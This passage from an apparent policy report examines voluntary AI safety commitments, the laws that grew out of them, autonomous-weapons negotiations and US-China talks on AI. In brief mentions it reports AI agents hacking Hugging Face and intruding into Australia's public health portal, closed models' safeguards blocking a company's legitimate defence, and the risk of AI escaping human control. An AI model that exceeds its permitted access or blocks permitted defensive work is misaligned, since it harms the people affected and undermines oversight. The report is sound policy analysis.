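Stelling and colleagues also found many of the commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. A 2025 dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the difficulty. Google released the model in March and published the first details of its safety tests some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The commitments call for transparency but set no deadline for publishing test results, so both sides could defend their position.

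Some companies have also weakened their promises to stop. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt training if it could not guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. This weakens the case for relying on pledges, because it implies that a company will show restraint only if it expects its competitors to do the same, an assurance that a binding rule could provide.

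Companies sometimes hold back without a legal order. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). But the company was already under heavy pressure over the Hugging Face incident, so its promises in Seoul may have had little influence on the decision.

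In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code, under which organisations answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk. The first 20 reports appeared that April. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, along with many Japanese companies. Common questions make the answers easier to compare, but nobody checks whether they are true. Nobody can calculate a participation rate either, because companies do not sign the code and so there is no list of those that ought to report.

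### What public documents can miss

A score based on public documents can be too low, because the 2023 signatories never promised to publish evidence of what they had done, except under the commitment on public reporting. Wang and colleagues note that a company may have good reasons to hide how it protects its model weights or watches for disloyal staff, since a thief could use the details. Some of the eleven companies that got no points for weight security may therefore have had sound protection.

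A score can also be too high, because documents describe a policy better than they describe daily practice. OpenAI's record in 2026 shows how much the two can differ. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball recounts a *New York Times* report that executives had pressed for faster testing and that staff concerns about security went unheeded months before the Hugging Face hack.

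Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, adds that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had intruded into Australia's public health portal. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, but days later left the case off its published list of incidents, so a researcher who relied on that list would have missed it. This does not contradict the company's score of 83%, which covers the period to the end of 2024.

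The lack of a comparison is a more serious problem than either kind of error. OpenAI had hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House to do such testing. The testing earns OpenAI points under the commitments, but the commitments did not cause it. Pawlak and Rupp's count of EU cyber activities has the same weakness. To measure the effect of a pledge, researchers would need to know what each company did before it signed, or compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did and what they would not otherwise have done.

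### How a definition became law

A pledge that companies keep poorly can still provide material for a law. In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen argue that soft law lets governments try out commitments before making them formal. They mention the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which had no legal force when the UN adopted it in 1948. The clearest example in AI is the OECD's definition of an AI system.

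In 2019 the OECD described an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. The US Congress used nearly the same wording in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021.

The European Commission also borrowed some of the wording when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but it added a list of the programming techniques that would count as AI. Critics objected that the list would soon be out of date and that it covered ordinary statistical software.

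The OECD revised its definition in November 2023 to cover systems that generate content, that change after release, or whose goals are implicit in their training. European negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act a month later. They dropped the list of techniques and used most of the OECD's new wording, which has been binding across the EU since February 2025. Lawmakers in Colorado and California have adopted close variants.

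This definition spread easily because governments give up almost nothing by adopting it, and companies benefit from having the same definition across markets. It also helped that the EU took part in the OECD's work and wanted wording it could use in the Act, so the binding law and the non-binding text influenced each other.

A definition imposes no duties by itself, and governments can use it in ways its drafters did not foresee. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Görgen, the order defines the new term exactly as existing law defines the old one. The American government therefore probably defines superintelligence, for now, using the OECD's description of any system that makes predictions.

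### How safety frameworks became legal duties

The company frameworks are a harder test of voluntary pledges because they cost money to write and follow. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the Seoul commitments drew on these three, so the practice spread from a few companies to an international pledge before any law required it.

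By December 2023, before the Seoul summit, EU negotiators had agreed that developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. The AI Act does not explain exactly how, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025. Under the code, a company writes a safety framework, sets risk levels in advance and explains what it will do if a model reaches them. These steps closely resemble the Seoul commitments.

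Companies must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary EU code. Meta refused to sign, so it must show that it complies in some other way. The duties took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is a clearer example of a voluntary commitment becoming a legal requirement. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which was previously voluntary. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

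New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

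These laws have raised obligation much more than precision, on the scales that Abbott and colleagues proposed. California specifies which subjects a company's framework must cover but largely lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found the existing frameworks vague, and a law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to keep those promises vague. Audits may help, because an auditor can report that a framework is too imprecise to check.

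The fines also differ greatly. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the European maximum would be €1.5 billion. A $1 million penalty would hardly matter to such a company financially, although the publicity might.

Voluntary frameworks came before these laws, which suggests that they helped the laws pass. Legislators could point out that leading companies already did most of what a bill required. Those companies also had an interest in holding competitors to the same rules, as European chemical exporters did in the 1990s. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

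But existing practice may also have limited what legislators asked for. The stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required yearly outside audits. SB 53 left them out, and no state required them until Illinois did in 2026. Companies had accepted frameworks more readily than audits, and the laws followed the same pattern.

### The commitment of 29 September 2026

The federal government has moved back and forth between voluntary and binding measures. The Biden-Harris Administration announced the 2023 pledge in a fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, in which it also promised an executive order and said it would pursue legislation. The companies agreed to keep their commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

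President Biden signed the order that October, and it required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked this binding measure in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments that preceded it.

An early draft of an executive order that Trump considered in 2026 would have required 90 days of testing before companies released their most capable models, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The White House scrapped the draft in May after weeks of internal conflict. The order Trump signed in June instead asks companies to submit models for review 30 days before release, and they may decline.

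The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities followed on 29 September. Trump signed it at the White House with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive attended the lunch but did not sign.

Under the commitment, each company is to set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. It should also give a team the authority to stop models from breaking into other computer systems, and hire an independent auditor to judge whether the controls work. A committee of the company's board should then review the findings.

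Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. A public promise can still have legal consequences in the United States, because the Federal Trade Commission may act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that advertised an audit and never carried it out could be at risk. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the commission.

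Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps in the commitment in some form. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research institute on technology and society, argued that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more positive. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* called the commitment in many ways a step forward and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that left other questions open.

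The commitment has become more specific since September. A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the administration published deadlines it had agreed with the six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company should have a safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold its first board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

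| Measure | Start | Legally binding | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | No | Largely left to each company |
| EU AI Act and code | August 2025 | Yes | Outside evaluators in many cases |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes | None required |
| White House commitment | September 2026 | No | Auditor to be hired by 31 December 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Yes | None required |
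| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Yes | Yearly audit from 2028 |

### Preparation for a law, or a replacement?

There are signs that the White House commitment could prepare the way for binding rules. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, and Zuckerberg told reporters the commitment was a start. Görgen reports that Amodei took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader the day before he signed, so at least one signatory wanted a law. The promise of an outside auditor also goes further than the laws of California and New York, and it takes effect more than a year before the first audits in Illinois. If the six companies get used to auditors, they will have less reason to oppose a law that requires audits.

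The Trump administration seems to want voluntary commitments to replace binding rules. Trump still opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and he said on the day of the signing that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance, speaking the same day, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The Biden administration, by contrast, had announced its voluntary commitments together with a plan for binding measures.

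The timing is also consistent with a government trying to relieve pressure for a law without passing one. The meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, which were rising five weeks before an election.

But a federal law was unlikely in September 2026, with or without the commitment. Congress was deadlocked, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the proposals of an earlier congressional task force were already obsolete. The commitment therefore did little harm to supporters of legislation at the time. The June order is better evidence that voluntary measures can replace binding ones, because officials had drafted a mandatory rule and then issued a voluntary one instead. Even in that case, nobody outside the White House can be sure that Trump would have signed the stricter version.

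The state laws still apply to the companies that made the commitment, but Congress could use the commitment to justify overriding those laws. Some members have tried before, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A federal law that copied the commitment and overrode the laws in California, New York and Illinois would be binding, but it could leave the companies with fewer duties than they have now.

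Legislators can learn from a voluntary commitment only if they see its results. In the voluntary procedure for hazardous chemicals, governments could see whether exporters respected their decisions. Under the White House commitment, auditors report to the boards of the companies that hire them, and Görgen objects that no public authority will receive their findings. He also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to launch their own standards body by early 2027, which could leave the companies writing the standards as well as paying for the audits.

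On balance, the commitment currently takes the place of federal rules more than it prepares for them, although this could change quickly. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and the companies' second set of deadlines falls at the end of that month. None of the dated steps agreed in December requires the companies to publish a report, but if they published one after six months, as Wang and colleagues advise, legislators would have it by the end of March.

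## Autonomous weapons as a test of norm-building in AI

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for longer than almost any other use of AI. Once activated, these weapons can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. UN talks on them began in 2014, and campaigners, scientists and diplomats have since tried nearly every method of building a norm. By November 2026 about half the world's governments supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them, but negotiations had not begun.

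### From a campaign to an expert group

Chesterman dates the first efforts at global regulation of autonomous weapons to about 2009, when academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. Weeks later Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked every government to stop testing, making and using such weapons until there were international rules.

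No major military power declared a moratorium, but the appeal helped put the subject on the agenda of the CCW, the Geneva treaty body that had failed to ban landmines. Its members held informal talks from 2014 and handed the work to a group of government experts in 2017. The campaign had the features that Keck and Sikkink associate with success, and prominent computer scientists supported it. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, from the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, concludes that governments understood the dangers well enough but lacked the political will to act.

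In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. They agreed that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people must remain responsible for using them, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principles do not specify which decisions a machine may make.

More detailed work began in 2024 under a mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft after each round of talks. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), support grew for two tiers of rules, one prohibiting weapons that nobody could use in compliance with the laws of war and the other restricting the rest. Governments still disagreed about which weapons belonged in which tier.

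### The votes in New York

In 2023, Austria and its partners took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly has adopted three resolutions on autonomous weapons, none of them legally binding. Each went through the First Committee, where all members vote on disarmament questions, before reaching the Assembly.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | Share of votes in favour | United States |
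|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | 93% | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | 91% | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | 92% | Against |

Within the committee, the share of votes in favour hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, and most of the drop in their number reflects fewer countries voting. A podcast from the software company ELECTE attributes a fall from 166 votes to 156 to the United States changing sides, but it compares the 2024 vote in the full Assembly with the 2025 vote in the committee. The American switch still matters because the United States is a critical state, and it joined Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel in opposing a text it had previously supported.

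The 2025 resolution urged the experts to finish their work "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots noted. Two months earlier, only 42 CCW members had signed a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate. As in Granovetter's threshold model, governments join more readily when they give up less by joining. Even the 42 had not committed to a treaty, because their statement left open whether the new instrument should be binding.

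### Pledges on military AI

Other governments preferred voluntary commitments covering all military uses of AI. The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. At The Hague in February 2023, more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. About 60 endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Just Security, a law and policy journal, had noted before the summit that the United States would no longer drive the discussions and that Russia would be absent.

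The United States wrote its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it presented at The Hague and revised that November. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed it. They agreed to test military AI rigorously, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised one left this out.

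The pledges were easier to agree on than a treaty, but support for them has not grown steadily, and they have not become law. They may also have divided the work between the autonomous weapons talks and the wider discussions of military AI. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warned that governments might be missing an opportunity to align the two.

### An agreed phrase with a disputed meaning

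The idea that people should keep control of weapons has spread widely. A 2012 Pentagon directive required designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In 2013 the British organisation Article 36 popularised a stricter-sounding phrase, "meaningful human control". By 2025 the draft in Geneva referred to "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which most governments could accept. Nigeria's defence minister spoke of "meaningful human control and judgement" in September 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

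Bruun and colleagues show that parties using the same wording disagree substantially about human control. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) hold that the laws of war already require it, which would make attacking with a weapon that nobody controls illegal now. The United States regards human control as a useful way to comply with those laws but not a legal duty in itself, so a commander could do without it if the attack complied in some other way. India and Israel asked whether control would have to cover a weapon's design and deployment as well as its use.

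Governments dispute the definition of the weapons for similar reasons. India, Japan and Singapore want it to cover only weapons that identify possible targets, select one and attack it. If an officer marked twenty tanks on a map and a drone chose which to destroy, that definition might leave the drone outside the rules, because a person identified the possible targets. Most other governments, including Britain and New Zealand, would leave out the word "identify", which would make it easier to include the drone.

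China, Israel, Russia and the United States also want to keep the word "lethal". Most governments fear that keeping it would exempt weapons that injure people or destroy property. Both disputes are partly about which of a country's existing weapons a treaty would cover. So the spread of the phrase is good evidence that governments feel obliged to endorse human control, but weak evidence that they would accept the same limits.

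### What the consensus rule does

The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block an agenda or a procedural change as well as a treaty text. In 2024 Russia proposed letting each non-governmental organisation speak only once, and only in a "nonpoliticized" manner. The United States, Austria and others rejected the idea, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring programme. The president of the 2025 annual meeting was nominated on the understanding that the meeting would be short. Delegates skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes.

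A member that dislikes a new CCW protocol can avoid its duties by not joining. The consensus rule goes further and lets that member stop others from using the forum to write rules for themselves.

Agreement is still possible under a consensus rule. In 1995 the same body adopted a ban on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States had dropped its opposition shortly beforehand, and it later joined the ban, as did Russia and China. Blinding lasers offered only a modest military advantage, so governments gave up little by banning them. The consensus rule mattered less in that case because the leading powers wanted much the same thing.

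### The conference of November 2026

In a single week of talks in 2026, the number of governments ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. A group of African states accounted for part of the rise. On 4 September the experts adopted their final report by consensus. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it "not the ceiling" but "the floor", though the United States and Russia had already weakened it considerably.

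The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November to decide what came next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol within a year. A majority backed a slower proposal to finish one by 2028. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* published the campaign's own count of supporters. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) shows that the count includes states that were only open to negotiating.

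Russia argued that existing law was sufficient and raised procedural objections from the first day, when it blocked the agenda. The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed taking five years. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia was deliberately stalling, while the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the newspaper's report, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also favoured a non-binding agreement. France and Germany had signed the joint statement of 42 states in 2025, so a government may want to negotiate without wanting to be bound.

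Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording of the majority's proposal changed through the final night. By Thursday evening, other delegations had put square brackets, which mark disputed text, around every operative part. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term few delegates could explain. The majority then offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts, which members would presume to be a protocol, but later dropped that presumption.

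At about two in the morning, the draft text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Both phrases had been removed by half past three. Shortly before five, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

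The expert group will do this work in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Legal status was the point on which members could not agree, and they could adopt a mandate only by postponing that decision.

### How much the new mandate is worth

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, as calling the result "a significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

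On paper, the experts have moved from formulating elements of an instrument to writing the instrument. The verb "elaborate" need not prevent a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, acting on a Russian proposal, created a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the treaty five years later. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention. The word "instrument" is a greater weakness in the Geneva mandate, because it could mean a treaty or another set of principles.

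Russia and the United States can also use the consensus rule again, both when the experts try to agree on a text and when members decide its legal status. In mid-2023, Guterres called for a binding agreement by 2026. But in March 2026, In den Bosch acknowledged that governments would realistically miss this deadline and were struggling to agree even on non-binding elements (Al-Monitor, 2026).

### What armies are doing meanwhile

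Armies can build a norm through practice while diplomats discuss a different one. Chesterman observes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its defence against Russia. If a country under attack may use them without criticism, others will expect the same treatment. Activists say drones that can strike on their own have had only limited use so far, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil's ambassador to the talks, Frederico Meyer, told the agency that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

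The *Guardian* reported that Israel and the United States had used AI to recommend targets in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and that the American military was aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. Fifty officers sharing that work would each have three minutes per decision, and ten would each have 36 seconds. Because a person would still approve every strike, these systems might not count as autonomous weapons, and a treaty on such weapons could fail to cover them.

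Both militaries maintain that people make the final decision. This is some evidence that the norm of human control survives, just as American excuses about landmines in Korea were evidence of a norm against mines. But armies can keep a norm in name while reducing what it requires. Ingvild Bode, a political scientist who studies how practice shapes such norms, has found this pattern in air-defence systems, whose operators often have little time or information to question the computer's output. In 2003 an American Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and shot down a British jet.

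Companies have tried to defend the norm through contracts. In early 2026 Anthropic publicly clashed with the Pentagon after Dario Amodei asked that its Claude model not be used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI's agreement confined its models to cloud computing, which the company said would keep them from being built directly into weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Such terms can take effect much faster than a treaty, but they bind only one supplier, and the customer can look for another.

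### Leaving the forum

Campaigners responded to the November decision by looking beyond the CCW. Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International's newsletter, argued that serious governments must now pursue rules elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had reminded governments in August that they would have another procedural option if consensus failed. Austria is the most likely state to lead, since it hosted a large conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in 2024 and sponsored all three General Assembly resolutions.

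Supporters could negotiate a treaty in the General Assembly or, as with the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, outside the UN. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on earlier disarmament treaties, told the *Guardian* that governments can negotiate one within 15 months. Yet Bruun and colleagues found that in 2025 most states still considered the CCW the best place for the work. The researchers expected the alternatives to become more attractive if the experts failed to agree on a way forward. The new mandate may weaken that effect, since a hesitant government can say it wants to wait for the results in 2028.

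ELECTE's *The Treaty That Explains Everything* states the main objection, that a treaty without the United States, Russia, China, Israel and India "regulates practically nothing". Those countries make most autonomous weapons. China might be less of an obstacle than the others, since the *Guardian* listed it among the governments willing to consider a new protocol, but China has also defended a narrow definition of these weapons.

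Supporters reply that a treaty can stigmatise a weapon even among countries that never join, as the landmine ban did for about two decades. A treaty could also stop its members from exporting components, complicate joint operations with allies that use the weapons, and finally settle a definition of autonomous weapons. But stigma seems to work best on weapons that armies can manage without. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed country has joined it or given up its weapons.

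Autonomous weapons may be harder to stigmatise than landmines. A landmine is recognisable when someone digs it up, but a drone that chose its own target can look identical to one that an operator steered, and the software that would distinguish them may have burned with the wreckage. Autonomy is also becoming more useful, because a drone that needs no radio link keeps flying when the enemy jams the signal. A treaty among willing states would still be worth having for the countries it protected from one another, but it would probably restrain everyone else less than the landmine ban has.

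### How far the case applies to advanced AI

The talks on autonomous weapons show that a norm can be popular and often repeated without becoming a treaty. About half the world's governments were at least open to binding rules, well above the third that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a tipping point, but a few states still prevented negotiations. Chesterman notes that governments with more capacity to deploy the weapons have tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. This is a bad sign for limits on advanced AI, where two countries have most of the capacity.

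The consensus rule and the opposition of military powers were both present throughout, so it is impossible to tell from this case which did more to delay a treaty. If a majority now writes a treaty in another forum, seeing which states join will help distinguish the two effects. It is also hard to blame the nonbinding texts for the delay, because the main opponents would probably have refused a treaty in 2019 even without the guiding principles, and the principles later supplied material for the draft.

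Agreement on advanced AI could be easier to reach than agreement on autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon mostly endangers the other side, whereas an AI system that escaped human control could harm the country that built it. Rival governments therefore share an interest in preventing such an escape, even if each still wants the more capable systems. Few companies can train the largest models, while dozens of countries can build armed drones. A rule about computing power or safety tests might also be easier to define than "meaningful" control.

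The slow pace of the CCW talks is a disadvantage. If the experts use all of their new mandate, fourteen years will have passed between the first talks and a decision on whether the text should be binding. If negotiators on advanced AI moved at that pace, they would be writing rules for systems that no longer resembled the ones they had started with.

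## Talks between governments on advanced AI

Since 2024, governments have discussed international rules on AI mainly at the United Nations and in meetings between American and Chinese leaders. They have not yet agreed on any legal limit on how capable an AI system may become. The most practical result is a September 2026 agreement between the United States and China to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

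### The resolutions and the nuclear statement of 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. The Assembly called for safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and for an end to the use of systems that are impossible to operate in line with human rights law. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop and use AI, which the United States supported. Both resolutions passed without a vote. Neither is binding, and neither covers military AI or sets special rules for the most capable systems.

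The United States had emphasised safety and rights, while China had emphasised access to the technology. Each could support the other's text because doing so required no concessions. This goodwill did not last after the American presidency changed, and in February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel.

President Biden and President Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, and American officials had been asking China to follow. The American and Chinese governments published separate accounts of the meeting, but they produced no treaty text and set up no means of checking compliance.

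The promise probably required little of either government, as neither was known to want to let a computer decide when to start a nuclear war. It still allowed an AI system to interpret radar data and recommend a launch, and a president might have only minutes to question that advice. But the two states that mattered most had agreed on a specific limit, which no larger group of countries had got them to do.

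Part of the norm entered American law in December 2024, when the annual defence act made it US policy that using AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Congress began work on the act before the Lima meeting, so the two leaders' statement may not have influenced it.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held on 6 and 7 July 2026, brought in far more countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. The UN's advisory body had found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives. If all 163 delegations came from the UN's 193 members, 30 were absent, so at least 88 of those 118 attended.

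The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the two co-chairs saw four areas where agreement was emerging. First, AI could greatly help development if countries gained the capacity to build and govern it, not just access to it. Second, gaps in computing power, data and skills were determining who benefited. Third, governments should protect human rights, and children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life. Fourth, nobody could govern AI alone, so the UN was a useful place to coordinate. None of the four dealt with limits on advanced AI, although the UN's scientific panel had just warned that capabilities were growing faster than anyone could govern them.

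The General Assembly created the Dialogue as a forum for exchanging views on civilian AI, and the forum had no power to adopt rules or open treaty negotiations. Its main product was the co-chairs' own summary. Governments did not negotiate the summary line by line, so a government can ignore it without breaking a commitment. The second session will take place in New York in May 2027.

Such a meeting could still affect a later treaty by showing what most governments would want in return for joining. In 1990, for example, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for giving up CFCs, and China and India joined within two years. Many of the countries at the Dialogue wanted computing power and training, so they might accept limits on advanced AI more readily if a treaty also offered these.

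### China's new organisation

China is already offering countries access to AI through its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and China launched it a year later. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that it has 29 member countries, none of them major Western democracies. China has presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating the technology.

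Shaffer and Pollack would expect a government to build up a second forum if it dislikes the rules the first might produce. The new organisation partly fits this pattern, because China can shape its work without American opposition. But China also takes part in the UN's panel and Dialogue, and there is no treaty on advanced AI for the organisation to undermine. For now, the organisation is better evidence of governments wanting different things from cooperation than of China trying to prevent limits on AI.

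### A week in September 2026

On Sunday 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents affecting national security. The talks did not cover US chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two days later President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

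The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, with company leaders among the speakers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's promises, and after that a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He added that his company had slowed development before and would do so again, which Roytburg thinks undercuts the industry's usual claim that competition prevents it from slowing down.

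Other speakers worried about who would control AI under such a system. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had hacked that summer. He told the Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked it, so it used an open Chinese model instead. In his view, powerful AI is less dangerous than having only a few companies and countries control it. Pakistan, a founding member of China's organisation, warned against safety measures that became "instruments of denial of technology".

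The Security Council could in principle make a norm binding without a treaty. In 2004 it required every UN member to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. It could impose a similar duty concerning AI and biological weapons, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto it.

On 24 September, before meeting Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, referring to the Department of Justice. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control. The same day, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).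 Biden administration officials had already met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI.

By 26 September the US and Chinese governments had both announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. The announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in their name for the subject, which the White House called "super intelligence" and China called "AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

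Bessent's proposal is compatible with Trump's speech because an alert channel does not restrict what American companies build or give the UN a role. The Trump administration was willing to exchange warnings with one rival, which is a smaller commitment than accepting international limits.

### What has happened since

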